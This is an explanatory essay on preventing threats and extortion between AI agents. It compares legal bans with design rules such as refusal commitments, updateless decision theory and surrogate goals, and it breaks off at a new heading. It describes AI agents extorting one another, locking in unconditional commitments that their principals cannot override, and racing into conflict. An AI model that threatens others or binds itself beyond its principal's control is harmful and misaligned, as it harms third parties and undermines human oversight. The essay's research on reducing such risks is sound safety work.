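# Banning threats or requiring AI agents to be threat-resistant

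## What is a threat between AI agents, and how would a ban stop it?

An AI agent is a computer system that acts on behalf of a person or organisation, its principal. Agents can buy, sell and negotiate, and when two of them bargain, one can threaten the other, as people and states do. Two kinds of rule have come out of work on this problem by game theorists, philosophers of coercion and researchers on advanced AI. A threat ban forbids agents to make threats and punishes those that do. A design rule does not punish the threatener, but requires developers to build agents so that threats against them gain nothing or do little harm. Both rules need an enforcer, a body with the power to apply a rule to all agents in its reach. No such body polices threats among AI agents today, so the arguments for either rule rely on theory and on human law against robbery, extortion and blackmail.

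### The parts of a threat

A threat is an announced intention to harm someone, in a way that also hurts oneself, unless they meet a demand. The agent making the threat is the threatener, and the agent facing it is the target. The target concedes if it gives the threatener what it demands. The threatener carries out the threat if it does the announced harm after the target refuses.

Tobias Baumann, who researches ways to prevent suffering on a very large scale, gives a simple example in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice threatens to press a button that would destroy all of Bob's money unless he sends her $1,000. Pressing it would cost her $500. The $1,000 is the demand, Bob's $10,000 loss is the harm, and the $500 is the cost of carrying out the threat. The remaining part is credibility, which is how strongly Bob believes that Alice would press the button.

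Alice's threat is hard to believe because pressing the button would cost her $500. A state that announces it will fight if attacked may only be describing what it would do anyway, but Alice has no reason to press the button for its own sake. Before Bob answers, she would rather have his $1,000, and after he refuses, pressing it only makes her poorer. It therefore helps her to bind herself to pressing it if he refuses, and to make sure Bob knows she has. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, modelled a threatener who cannot bind herself and found that a threat that is costly to carry out then extracts no money. Bob must also believe that Alice won't press the button if he pays, since otherwise he has no reason to pay.

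People can commit to carrying out a threat by staking their reputation, signing a contract with a third party, or handing the matter to someone whose salary depends on following through. AI agents may have better ways to commit. Baumann considers agents that can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might foresee that the target won't concede, and so make no threat. It is just as plausible that the threatener verifiably commits to doing the harm, and that the target foresees this and gives in. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution even in this ideal case, so we can't count on threats disappearing on their own as agents become smarter and more transparent.

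### Offers, warnings and the baseline

A ban has to catch Alice without blocking ordinary business, and the wording of an agent's proposal is not enough to tell the two apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out that a robber and a drug company could both make you choose between your money and your life, but only the robber would be threatening you.

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed the test that most later writers start from in a 1969 essay. A proposal has two branches, and it is a threat if the branch the recipient likes less would leave them worse off than a baseline, which Nozick described as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The robber's branches are "keep your valuables and I hurt you" and "hand them over and I do not". The passer-by likes the first one less, and people who keep their valuables do not normally get hurt, so the robber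 has made a threat. A travel agent's less attractive branch is "do not pay and you get no holiday". Nobody normally gets a free holiday, so the proposal is an offer. By this test, an AI agent makes a threat if it promises to flood a rival's servers with junk requests unless the rival pays, but not if it refuses to store the rival's data without a fee.

A warning differs from both because the speaker predicts a harm that does not depend on the speaker's choice. American labour law draws this line for employers and unions. In 1969 the Supreme Court allowed an employer to predict a union's effects on the company only if the prediction rested on objective fact and concerned "demonstrably probable consequences beyond his control". The Ninth Circuit decided *National Labor Relations Board, Petitioner, v. Bay Cities Metal Trades Council* (1993) on the same point. A union had written that strikebreakers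 might lose their benefits, and the court observed that the union had offered no facts in support. An AI agent that tells another "your supplier is about to fail" gives a warning if the statement is true and the agent plays no part in causing the failure.

Classifying a proposal becomes difficult when people disagree about the baseline. In a hard case from Nozick, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, since a beating would leave the slave no worse off than usual, but it is a threat if the baseline is what ought to happen, which is that nobody beats him. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses whichever one the recipient prefers, which makes this proposal a threat, as most readers would want. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* recounts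 another of his cases, in which a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 one day demands a disagreeable task as well. Under the same rule, the baseline here is the usual sale, although few would say that the addict has a moral claim to it.

Suppose an AI agent has slowed down a competitor's data feed every night for a year and now proposes to stop for a fee. If the enforcer takes past behaviour as the baseline, the proposal counts as an offer rather than a threat, so any agent can escape the ban by doing the harm first and charging to stop it later.

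Other baselines also have problems. If the baseline were what the recipient wants, every disconnection notice would count as coercion, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, customers would like their electricity for free. The legal philosopher Alan Wertheimer held that a proposal is a threat when it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, which usually means that it would violate their rights. That works where there is an agreed list of rights, but nobody has written one for AI agents. Baumann suggests as a possible default what an agent would have done if it were simply maximising its own utility. This suits software, since an enforcer could in principle run the agent with the chance of payment removed and see what it does. But Baumann himself points out that a law punishing people for failing to help in an emergency would then count as extortion,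 because a pure egoist would have walked past.

A sensible ban would also allow many kinds of commercial pressure. Harry Frankfurt, in an objection to Nozick described in the teaching handout *Coercion* (2026), gave the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made a poorer offer. Shavell, in an economic analysis of the laws against threats, says that buyers commonly and legally threaten to take their business elsewhere unless the price falls.

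The ban itself also needs an exemption, because an enforcer that announces "if you make a threat, I will punish you, even if doing so leaves me worse off" fits the definition of a threat given above. Baumann classes such penalties as retaliation, meaning harm done only in response to someone else's harmful or uncooperative act. He observes that most agents are better off where retaliation is possible and worse off where extortion is. The distinction is practical, and he admits that the lines blur.

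### A worked example

The two rules are easier to compare with numbers. Suppose that what the threatener demands is worth 10 to both sides. Carrying out the threat costs the threatener 2 and harms the target by 30. The target concedes half the time, and the threatener always carries out a threat that the target has refused. On average, each threat then brings:

- to the threatener: ½ × 10 − ½ × 2 = 4
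- to the target: −½ × 10 − ½ × 30 = −20

A target that fully believed the threat and considered only this encounter would always concede, since it would lose 10 by conceding and 30 by refusing. The rate of one half represents a population in which some targets doubt the threatener and others refuse because conceding would invite more threats. The assumption that refusal always leads to harm means that the threatener can commit itself to carrying out the threat.

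Together, the two agents lose an average of 16 per threat, all of it from refusals. A concession only moves 10 from the target to the threatener. When the target refuses, it loses 30 and the threatener loses 2, for a total of 32. The threatener still gains on average, so it keeps making threats.

### The ban as deterrence

A ban works on the threatener's side of this sum. If the enforcer catches a share *q* of all threats and imposes a penalty *F* each time, the threatener expects to lose *q* × *F* per threat, and threats stop paying once

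*q* × *F* > 4.

With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed 40, which is four times the demand and more than the harm. An enforcer that thought it fair to make the punishment equal to the harm would set the penalty at 30. The threatener would then expect to lose 3 to the penalty and still gain 1, so it would keep making threats. For a penalty of 30 to deter it, the enforcer would have to catch more than 13% of threats.

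In this simple model, a penalty below the threshold deters no one. Real threateners differ in what they stand to gain, so a weak ban would still deter those with the least to gain, but not those with the most, whose threats may well do the most damage.

If the enforcer sometimes punishes agents that made no threat, the penalty must be larger, because an agent is deterred only by how much making threats raises its chance of punishment. If the enforcer catches 10% of agents that make threats but also wrongly punishes 3% of those that don't, making threats raises that chance by only 7 percentage points, and the penalty has to rise above 57. An unclear baseline causes this problem, because an agent that cannot tell hard bargaining from a threat risks punishment for either.

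It helps a little if the enforcer makes a convicted threatener return what it extorted. The threatener then loses another 10 in the half of cases where the target conceded, which at 10% detection averages 0.5 per threat, so the penalty needs to exceed only 35. More importantly, a target that has paid now has a reason to report the threat.

Without some such reason it probably will not. It has lost its 10 and escaped the 30, and a report would bring it nothing. It may even do damage, since a target known to have paid attracts others; *Factors of extortion scenarios* treats this as the strongest of the side effects of giving in. The threatener can also make silence part of the demand. Suppose, then, that concessions never come to light, and that the enforcer detects 10% of the threats that targets refuse. The overall chance of detection falls to 5%, and the penalty has to exceed 80. The more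 readily targets concede, the worse this gets:

| Share of targets that concede | Threatener's expected gain | Penalty needed if 10% of all threats come to light | Penalty needed if only refused threats can come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | over 10 | over 13 |
| 50% | 4 | over 40 | over 80 |
| 75% | 7 | over 70 | over 280 |
| 90% | 8.8 | over 88 | over 880 |
| 100% | 10 | over 100 | no penalty is enough |

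The last column grows for two reasons at once, since each further concession adds to the threatener's gain and takes a case away from the enforcer. A ban that relies on visible harm is therefore weakest against the most successful threats, the ones so frightening that everybody pays. (Whether anyone could prove that a threat took place, even with a willing witness, is a separate difficulty.)

A different problem arises when the enforcer cannot reach the threatener. The enforcer may know who made the threat and have a penalty of 1,000 on its books. But if the threatener runs on hardware in a territory the enforcer does not control, or hides behind an untraceable identity, it expects to lose nothing and keeps its full gain of 4. Some agents will start out of reach and others will move there. In the example, an agent that faces certain punishment at home would pay up to 4 per threat for a safe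 place to operate from. Baumann thinks that the prospect of retaliation, including legal prosecution, may be one of the main reasons why extortion is fairly rare in human society. He suggests making sure that all future agents are "vulnerable" or risk-averse enough for penalties to deter them. Humans already meet that condition because they have bodies and savings and can go to prison, but it is much less clear that an AI agent would.

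Even when an enforcer can reach an agent, it cannot take more than the agent has. If every amount in the example is multiplied by a hundred, the threatener gains 400 per threat, so at 10% detection the penalty must exceed 4,000. An agent with total holdings of 1,000 cannot lose that much, so the enforcer would have to catch more than 40% of its threats to deter it. If the agent held only 300, even certain detection would fail to deter it. About the worst case for a ban is an agent that has little to lose and can do a great deal of harm. The opposite problem is an agent so powerful that the enforcer does not dare to punish it.

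### Threats among powerful future actors

The philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill discuss those extremes in the Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*, part of a series on improving the long-run future collected in *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025). They imagine a far future in which groups with very different values control enormous resources and bargain over how to use them. Trade gives them some grounds for optimism, because groups that want different things can often all get most of what they want, but threats could undo these gains.

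In their example, Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not care at all. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. She could instead threaten to destroy something he loves, or to withhold some good that she could easily produce. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry less about those cases, since a threat to do specific harm generally gives more leverage for the same personal sacrifice. If they are right, a ban only on harm below the baseline would leave agents free to refuse their help and still cover most of the threats that matter.

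Suppose that carrying out threats uses 1% of all resources. If good and bad things weigh equally, this lowers the value of the future by at most 2 percentage points, one for the good those resources might have done and one for the harm they do instead. If bad things weigh a hundred times as much as good ones, the same 1% outweighs everything else and the future is worse than nothing. Threats can also cause heavy losses without ever being carried out. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that people with the correct moral view would be less inclined to threaten others, and such people could lose most of their resources by conceding to threats.

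They conclude that we should try hard to prevent threats of this kind, even if that requires some sacrifice, but they doubt that a legal system which reliably did so would be stable and acceptable to all parties. Present-day law punishes threats to commit crimes, recognises duress in contracts, and has a concept of blackmail, but the threshold for blackmail is high. For example, Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money on the ground that he will otherwise be sad, however much this upsets her. They think no existing legal system draws the line so as to exclude every threat that destroys value, and they take this as a sign that an objective line might be very difficult to draw. This is the same dispute over the baseline, with much larger stakes. A shorter piece, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, also says that threats might be quite hard to prevent.

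The 1% is a supposition, and none of this is a forecast. The authors write that they have not looked far into the subject, and that little public writing on it exists, partly because learning about threats can make people likelier to make them. Still, their doubt about stability fits with part of Baumann's analysis. An agent that does not know whether it will end up threatening or threatened has good reason to support measures against threats, because threats destroy value on average. That reason disappears if the agent is confident it will only ever do the threatening, and a ban needs either that agent's consent or the power to overrule it.

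### Working on the target instead

A design rule would require developers to build threat resistance into AI agents that others might threaten. Besides hiring guards and relying on the police, a bank can put a time lock on its vault so that no clerk can open it before morning, whatever a robber says. Some lorries carry a sign stating that the driver has no control over the alarm and the locks, for the same reason. The enforcer of such a rule for AI agents would not have to find threateners, reach them or take anything from them. An agent that meets the requirement has some protection even against a distant threatener with nothing to lose.

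How much protection a target gets, and of what kind, depends on the design. An enforcer could aim for fewer threats, fewer concessions, or less harm from the threats that agents carry out. In the example, the target's expected loss of 20 consists of 5 from conceding and 15 from refusing. A ban removes both parts if it deters the threatener. If it doesn't, punishing somebody afterwards removes neither. A design can also remove only one part. Baumann's proposal in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* addresses only the loss from refusing. He says it is meant to prevent the terrible outcome when a threatener follows through, but does not prevent the loss of resources to extortion.

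A refusal commitment binds an agent never to concede to threats. It is meant to reduce concessions and, once threateners know of it, the number of threats. A surrogate goal is an added goal that has no value to the principal and draws threats away from what the principal does value. It is meant to reduce harm while leaving the number of threats and concessions roughly the same. A safe Pareto improvement is also meant to reduce harm. It changes how agents bargain in a way that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have bargained without it.

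So the choice of design depends on what the enforcer is worried about. If a surrogate goal works perfectly in the example, the principal's expected loss drops from 20 to 5, but the threatener still collects 4 on average and has a strong incentive to threaten again. That achieves most of what an enforcer wants if its main fear is that some threat ends in catastrophe, but it doesn't help if the enforcer fears that extortion will slowly make the most ruthless agents the richest.

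## Can an agent be built never to give in to threats?

In the worked example, an agent that decides case by case concedes to any threat it believes, because it would rather lose 10 than 30. The threatener can work out that it will gain 10 by threatening this agent, without ever having to give up the 2 that carrying out a threat would take, so it makes a threat and later makes another.

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) uses "consequentialists" to mean agents that consider only the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how their choice came about. He calls them cowards because they predictably give in to credible threats. A schoolchild who thinks this way may still refuse to hand over his lunch money, since paying a bully today invites more bullying tomorrow. Kokotajlo thinks such worries about reputation win out in most ordinary encounters. They no longer give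 the target enough reason to refuse when one threat is bad enough to outweigh all the later ones, or when the target doesn't expect to meet other threateners.

A commitment to refuse can remove the threatener's reason to make a threat. If the threatener knows that the target will refuse, it can't gain 10 by threatening, and it would lose 2 by carrying out the threat. It does better by making no threat, and the target then loses neither the 10 nor the 30. (A surrogate goal, by contrast, leaves the threatener's gain unchanged.) This works only if the target has the policy, and the threatener knows about it, before the threatener decides what to do. If the threatener finds out only after committing to carry out the threat, the policy makes the harm more likely.

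### How much refusal is enough

The target doesn't have to refuse every time. If it concedes with probability *p*, the threatener gains on average

10*p* − 2(1 − *p*),

which is above zero only if *p* is more than one sixth. Against a target that concedes one time in ten, the threatener loses an average of 0.8 per threat.

The threshold is the threatener's loss from carrying out the threat divided by the sum of that loss and the demand, here 2/12. The smaller the loss, the more often the target has to refuse. If the loss were only 0.1, the target could concede no more than about 1% of the time.

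The occasional concession also has to be unpredictable. Suppose an agent concedes only to very large threats, which make up one in ten of the threats it receives. A threatener that knows this will make only very large threats, and the agent will concede to all of them.

The same arithmetic applies to a whole population. Suppose some targets never concede, the rest concede half the time, and threateners can't tell them apart. Threats stop being worthwhile once more than two thirds of targets have the commitment, which protects the remaining targets too. But a commitment deters threateners only if they know about it, and if they can see which agents have one, they will threaten the others instead. This is a reason for a design rule to cover every agent that others might threaten.

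### Binding the agent, or changing how it decides

One way to build such an agent is to make it unable to give in. The economist Thomas Schelling made famous the idea that a bargainer can gain by visibly giving up some of its options. The standard illustration, which *The Commitment Races problem* also uses, is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, and if the other driver sees this in time, he has to swerve instead. A developer could similarly write the refusal to give in into an AI agent's code. The principal would also have to be unable to override it, because once a threat has arrived, the principal might rather pay 10 than lose 30.

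The alternative is to give the agent a decision theory, a general method for choosing, that leads it to refuse without any lock. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) recommends choosing a policy rather than a single act. A policy specifies what the agent would do in response to anything it might observe. In one of the paper's problems, a blackmailer has deployed a computer virus and wants payment. An agent that considers only its options from then on may find that paying is cheaper. But an agent comparing whole policies also counts how often each policy would get it blackmailed, and the best policy is to refuse even after seeing that the virus is out. Such theories are called "updateless" because the agent picks its policy before it updates on what it has observed. The name comes from the updateless decision theory Wei Dai proposed in 2009.

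*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) reaches the same answer by different reasoning. Its example agent, Fiona, gets a letter from a blackmailer who has predicted how she would respond. She imagines one world in which her method of deciding leads her to pay and another in which it leads her to refuse. The blackmailer's prediction depends on that same method, so it differs between the two worlds. In the world where she refuses, the blackmailer predicted her refusal and never wrote to her. She prefers that world, so she refuses, and because she decides this way, the blackmailer never sends the letter.

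The paper predicts "some lingering resistance" to the idea that people should refuse in real life, and understandably so. If Fiona would refuse but gets a letter anyway, the blackmailer either predicted wrongly or didn't care what she would do, and she will suffer the full harm when she refuses. Her reasoning is only as reliable as the blackmailer's predictions, and nobody can promise that every threatener will predict well.

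An agent with the right decision theory has one advantage over an agent with a lock, because it can work out when refusing would achieve nothing. *How to Give in to Threats* (Mikhail Samin, 2024) discusses tenants who pay their rent because they would otherwise be evicted. The landlord would evict them to let the flat to somebody who pays, whether or not this frightened other tenants. Refusing to pay wouldn't remove the landlord's reason to evict, so an agent that chooses by policy pays the rent. An agent following a crude rule of "never comply when someone says *or else*" would be evicted.

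### Taking a bad offer without rewarding it

Flat refusal works badly in ordinary bargaining, where two honest agents can disagree about what is fair. If each rejects everything below its own idea of a fair share, they lose deals that both wanted. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* that an agent should accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also ends up with less than it would have got from a fair one.

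In Yudkowsky's example, two agents get 12 each if they cooperate fully and 8 each if they don't cooperate at all. One agent offers terms that would give it 14 and the other 9. The second agent would gain 1 by accepting, but if it is known to accept such terms, others will never offer it anything else. Yudkowsky would have the second agent refuse. He would let it accept 10 for itself and 11 for the first agent, because the first agent would then have done better by offering 12 each. He notes that the same principle rules out giving in to blackmail.

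A later version of the rule uses chance. Samin explains it with the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or rejects, leaving both with nothing. Say there are 10 units, the fair share is 5, and the proposer offers 4 and keeps 6. If the responder accepts with probability *p*, the proposer expects 6*p*, which is less than the 5 from a fair offer as long as *p* is below 5/6. So the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6, or about 83%.

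| Offer to the responder | Proposer would keep | Responder accepts with probability just under | Proposer expects just under | Responder expects about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5/6 (83%) | 5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 5/7 (71%) | 5 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 9 | 5/9 (56%) | 5 | 0.6 |

The proposer can't gain by being greedy, and the responder still gets something most of the time. If the responder also lowers the probability of accepting a little further as offers get worse, the proposer can expect to end up with less the greedier the offer is. One reader suggested a simpler rule, in which the responder accepts an offer of 4 out of 10 with 40% probability. This doesn't reward greed either, but the responder rejects far more offers, including low ones made by honest mistake.

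For a threat, the fair result is that the threatener gets what it would have had without threatening, which in the worked example is nothing. The target must therefore keep its probability *p* of giving in low enough that 10*p* − 2(1 − *p*) is below zero, which again means less than one in six. To apply this limit, the target needs to know roughly how much the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat. If the target knows nothing about that loss, Samin advises it not to give in.

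A proposer can exploit the rule by making repeated offers. It can open with a terrible offer, which the responder may accept by chance, and improve it only after a rejection. In Samin's example, the proposer first asks for 9 out of 10 and gets it half the time. Otherwise it falls back on an even split, so it averages 7 and the responder averages 3. Samin suggests that the responder reject every opening offer, explain the rule, and leave only the final offer to chance. A commenter objected that people sometimes return with a better offer for good reasons, such as trying the alternatives and finding them worse than expected. The responder often can't tell this apart from a bargaining trick, and if it refuses to reopen talks, it loses good deals.

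### What counts as fair when one side has a weapon

Yudkowsky's rule also needs a fair share to start from, and he openly assumes one. *Cooperative Oracles* formalizes the rule for games with several players, but it too assumes a "fair set" for each player, meaning the outcomes that the player doesn't regard as exploitation. This assumption matters for threats because some well-known ways of calculating a fair division give more to the side that can do more damage.

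In 2022 the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor proposed a division called the ROSE value, meant to avoid this. To see the difference, suppose agent B owns a machine. If B keeps it to itself, B gets 5 and agent A gets nothing. If B shares it, B gets 3 and A gets 10, for a total of 13. The only thing A can do is pay B.

An older solution, the CoCo value, starts from a fight in which each side tries to get as far ahead of the other as it can, and then splits the gains from peace equally. In a fight B keeps the machine, so the starting point is 5 for B and 0 for A. Sharing adds 8 to their combined payoff, and splitting that equally gives B 9 and A 4. Now suppose B acquires a weapon that can lower A's payoff by 30 without lowering its own. The starting point becomes 5 for B and −30 for A, so peace adds 38 to their combined payoff. Splitting that equally gives B 24 instead of 9 and A −11 instead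 of 4, even though B never fires the weapon.

Under the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value, A pays B just enough to make sharing as good for B as B's own favourite option. B gets 5 (plus a tiny amount) and A gets 8. The weapon doesn't change this result, because B doesn't enjoy using it and it doesn't improve B's favourite option. When both agents can act as well as pay, the ROSE value is the average of the results with A moving first and with B moving first.

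This protects A against a weapon that does it the same harm whatever it does. Ordinary threats are more selective, because the harm comes only if the target refuses. Diffractor found that an agent that moves first can still gain from a weapon that does damage only when the target gives a reply the agent dislikes. The agent's gain depends on what it could win from the target, though, and no longer grows with the amount of damage. So the ROSE value removes the incentive to build ever more destructive weapons, but an agent can still gain by making threats. Diffractor later reported a successor that gets around selective threats but still needed a lot of work. Some games without side payments also have several ROSE solutions, so two agents that both accept the method could still disagree about which one to use.

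### Threateners that refusal does not stop

Refusal deters a threatener that predicts it correctly and cares about what it would lose. But some threateners will be mistaken, perhaps because they haven't heard of the target's policy or think it is a bluff. When that happens, the threatener loses 2 and the target loses 30.

Other threateners won't mind the loss from carrying out a threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that carrying out a threat can make the threatener look ruthless, so that other targets believe its next threat. If this reputation were worth 3 in the worked example, the threatener would gain 1 from every refusal, and refusing would never deter it. The paper suggests that the effect on reputation is more often bad for the threatener, but says this is far from clear.

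The most awkward case is a threatener that has already committed itself to carrying out the threat. Samin imagines playing against a stone with "Threat" written on it. He would refuse to give in, even though refusing can't change what the stone does, because agents that give in to stones get more stones thrown at them. A commenter objected that a driver should surely swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards the car, which gives threateners good reason to make themselves look like boulders. Samin replied that the driver should swerve for a natural boulder, but not for one that somebody set rolling because they expected drivers to swerve.

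This distinction is sensible, but the target can apply it only if it knows where the boulder came from. A threatener can hide that by sending a simple program with no power to negotiate, much as a company can staff its customer service line with people who have no authority to give refunds. The target may mistake the program for a natural hazard and give in, which rewards the threatener, or it may suspect a trick when the hazard is natural and get hit.

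Another commenter made a more basic objection. The target wants to adopt a policy of refusing no matter what the threatener does, so that the threatener has to adapt. But the threatener has the same reason to adopt a policy of carrying out its threats no matter what the target does. Choosing policies instead of single acts doesn't settle which side will adapt. Some other factor, such as cooperation among many targets, would have to favour the target, and the commenter noted that other factors could favour the threatener. This seems to me the main weakness in the claim that sufficiently clever agents won't face threats.

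Threateners might also punish agents for adopting the policy. Baumann calls a design "threatener-hostile" if it makes threats less attractive, as strong commitments to refuse do. Threateners lose income when such designs spread, so they may want to make an example of early adopters. They would target what the principal really values, since that is what could deter other principals. Baumann doesn't consider this objection decisive and thinks refusal may still be valuable. He suggests giving an agent a surrogate goal first, so that any punishment for a later commitment to refuse falls on something that doesn't matter.

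### When both sides commit

If both drivers in Chicken throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash. Kokotajlo worries that AI agents will have strong reasons to do something similar. The agent that commits first can force the other to adapt, so each wants to commit as early as possible, before it has learned much about the world or about the other agent. An agent counts as first if it binds itself before learning of the other's commitment, even if the other committed earlier by the clock, because it can't be swayed by something it doesn't yet know. Agents in this position have a reason to avoid finding out about each other, which is close to the opposite of what good bargaining needs.

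Two agents can get into this trouble even if neither is a bully. In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AIs each modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both respectable formulas for dividing a gain, but they can give different answers. Suppose that two agents have 10 units to divide and that the second has no use for more than 5. The Nash solution picks the division with the largest product of the two gains, which gives them 5 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain, so the first gets about 6.7 and the second about 3.3. If the first agent is rigidly committed to getting 6.7 and the second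 to getting 5, their claims add up to 11.7 and they get nothing, or worse. If the second agent followed Yudkowsky's rule instead, it would accept 3.3 with a probability of just under 75%, and the two would usually reach a deal.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, describes a simpler case in its 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in their demands during that delay, for a total of 120%.

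The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that the problem of incompatible demands can be solved just by having each AI drop its demand if it finds that the other's conflicts with it. An AI known to back down when demands clash gives the other a reason to demand more, so each may prefer to keep its commitment unconditional. Some people have argued that updateless agents don't need commitments in the usual sense. The group leaves that question open in its agenda and, for its own purposes, counts the decision to follow updateless decision theory as a commitment.

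An enforcer could require a waiting period before any commitment becomes binding. This would catch some of these collisions, but agents might then race to be the last to withdraw. Claims of a complete solution have not fared well so far. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that a superintelligent AI could resist outside influence by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining, more modest claim is that the method might stop a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster.

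Kokotajlo isn't sure that commitment races will be a big problem. Costly fights are fairly rare among humans, but he gives three reasons they may be more common among AIs. AIs can make drastic commitments just by changing their code, others may find those commitments easier to believe, and some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than any human. These are reasons for concern, but they don't establish how often such races would occur.

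The effects of a commitment to refuse threats depend heavily on how narrowly the developer writes it. An agent that refuses only clear threats of harm is less likely to come into conflict with others than one that treats any demand for more than it considers fair as a threat. But a narrow commitment also makes it easier to exploit the agent with threats disguised as hard bargaining.

### The price of refusing when threats persist

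All these failures can be put into one number. Let *f* be the share of the original threats that threateners still make after the target has adopted total refusal. Each of them costs the target 30, so the target now expects to lose 30*f* for every threat it used to face. Before, it conceded half the time and lost an average of 20. Refusal pays if

30*f* < 20,

which means that *f* must be below two thirds. If a tenth of the threats persist, the expected loss falls from 20 to 3. If three quarters persist, it rises to 22.5.

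Conceding just under one time in six slightly reduces the target's average loss from a threat made despite the policy, to about 26.7, and raises the break-even point to three quarters. This assumes that the same share of threats persists under both policies. It may not, because threateners who are almost deterred might keep threatening a target that sometimes concedes.

Refusal compares less favorably with always conceding. An agent that always concedes loses only 10 per threat, so if the number of threats stayed the same, refusal would do better only if *f* were below one third. But the number would soon rise, because a threatener gains 10 from each threat against such an agent, compared with 4 in the original example, and that would attract threateners who previously didn't find threats worth making.

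An enforcer that mainly fears catastrophe should use a stricter threshold than two thirds. In the original example, half of all threats end in the harm being done. Under total refusal, every threat that persists ends that way. If 60% of threats persist, the target's average loss falls from 20 to 18, but the number of threats carried out rises by a fifth. Refusal reduces actual harm only if it deters more than half of all threats. Any current estimate of that share for future AI agents is a guess.

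## How does a surrogate goal redirect a threat?

A refusal commitment does the most damage when someone makes a threat anyway. A surrogate goal prepares for that case by giving threateners a different target that is worthless to the principal.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work at the center in 2016. He mentioned the idea to Baumann, who published the first blog post about it in 2017 and coined the term.

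Baumann imagines an agent that wants money but cares even more about staying alive, and a threatener who says "pay me or I'll kill you". To protect itself, the agent adopts a strong dislike of platinum spheres exactly 42.82 cm across. If *U* is its original utility function (a score for how good each outcome is) and *V* is the score for avoiding the sphere, its new utility function is *U* + *V*. The threatener can now say "pay me or I'll make the sphere". If the agent refuses and the threatener follows through, the result is a useless platinum sphere weighing nearly 900 kg instead of the agent's death.

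Baumann doubts that people could change their own goals like this, although he wonders whether anger at flag burning works similarly. He thinks this is more realistic for advanced AI. An AI system that controls money and has learned what humans value is vulnerable to threats to harm what they value, including threats to kill people.

### The mechanism in numbers

Later work uses a simpler surrogate than platinum. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a business owner whose AI agent receives a threat from a rival, who will spend $100 on negative ads about the business unless it leaves the local market. The owner tells the agent to care just as much about the rival burning $100 as about the ads. The rival can then threaten to burn her own money instead, which would not hurt the owner.

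In the worked example, where the demand is 10, the harm is 30 and carrying out the threat costs 2, this goes as follows:

1. Before any threat arrives, the principal instructs its agent to treat a threatener's burning of 2 as if it were the harm of 30, and shows potential threateners that it has done so.
2. A threatener compares a default threat with a surrogate threat. Each would make the agent concede half the time, and each would cost 2 to carry out.
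3. The threatener makes the surrogate threat. The agent responds exactly as it would have responded to the default threat.
4. If the agent refuses, the threatener burns 2. The agent has failed at one of its goals, but the principal has lost nothing.

On average, each threat now brings:

- to the threatener: ½ × 10 − ½ × 2 = 4
- to the principal: −½ × 10 − ½ × 0 = −5

The target's expected loss, measured by what the principal values, falls from 20 to 5. The combined loss of the two sides falls from 16 to 1, which is the money the threatener burns in half the cases.

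With a surrogate goal, the threatener still gains 4 per threat, so it has the same reason as before to make another. Baumann warns that a malicious agent could use these gains to become more powerful. A commitment to refuse all threats could in principle end the gains, but the principal would lose 30 for each threat that persisted. Its average loss would be lower than with a perfect surrogate goal only if fewer than one in six of the original threats persisted.

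A surrogate goal won't deflect every threat either. If it deflects a share *d* of threats, the principal expects to lose 20 − 15*d*, which is 10 when *d* is two thirds.

Deflection is imperfect partly because the threatener in step 2 has no reason to prefer one threat to the other. The principal can give it a reason by slightly reducing what it has to burn for the surrogate threat. If the threatener has to burn only 1.9, it expects to gain 4.05 instead of 4. Alternatively, the agent can care slightly more about the new goal than about the old ones, as the Center on Long-Term Risk describes.

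Oesterheld and colleagues also mention the option of making the agent slightly less likely to concede to default threats. If it conceded to them 49% of the time, a default threat would bring only 3.88. The drawback is that some threateners may ignore the surrogate goal out of incompetence and make the default threat anyway. The agent would then be more likely to refuse and suffer the harm.

The threatener also has to believe that the goal is real. If it suspects a trick, it makes the default threat. The agent still has its original goals, so it reacts as it would have without the surrogate, and the principal is no worse off. A principal might be tempted to announce a fake goal, since its agent could then ignore threats to burn money. Threateners can foresee this and will want proof.

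Once an agent has a surrogate goal, it has a reason to hide it, because revealing what it wants to avoid invites threats. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the goal before adopting it, or building it into AI systems from the start.

### Keeping the goal out of ordinary conduct

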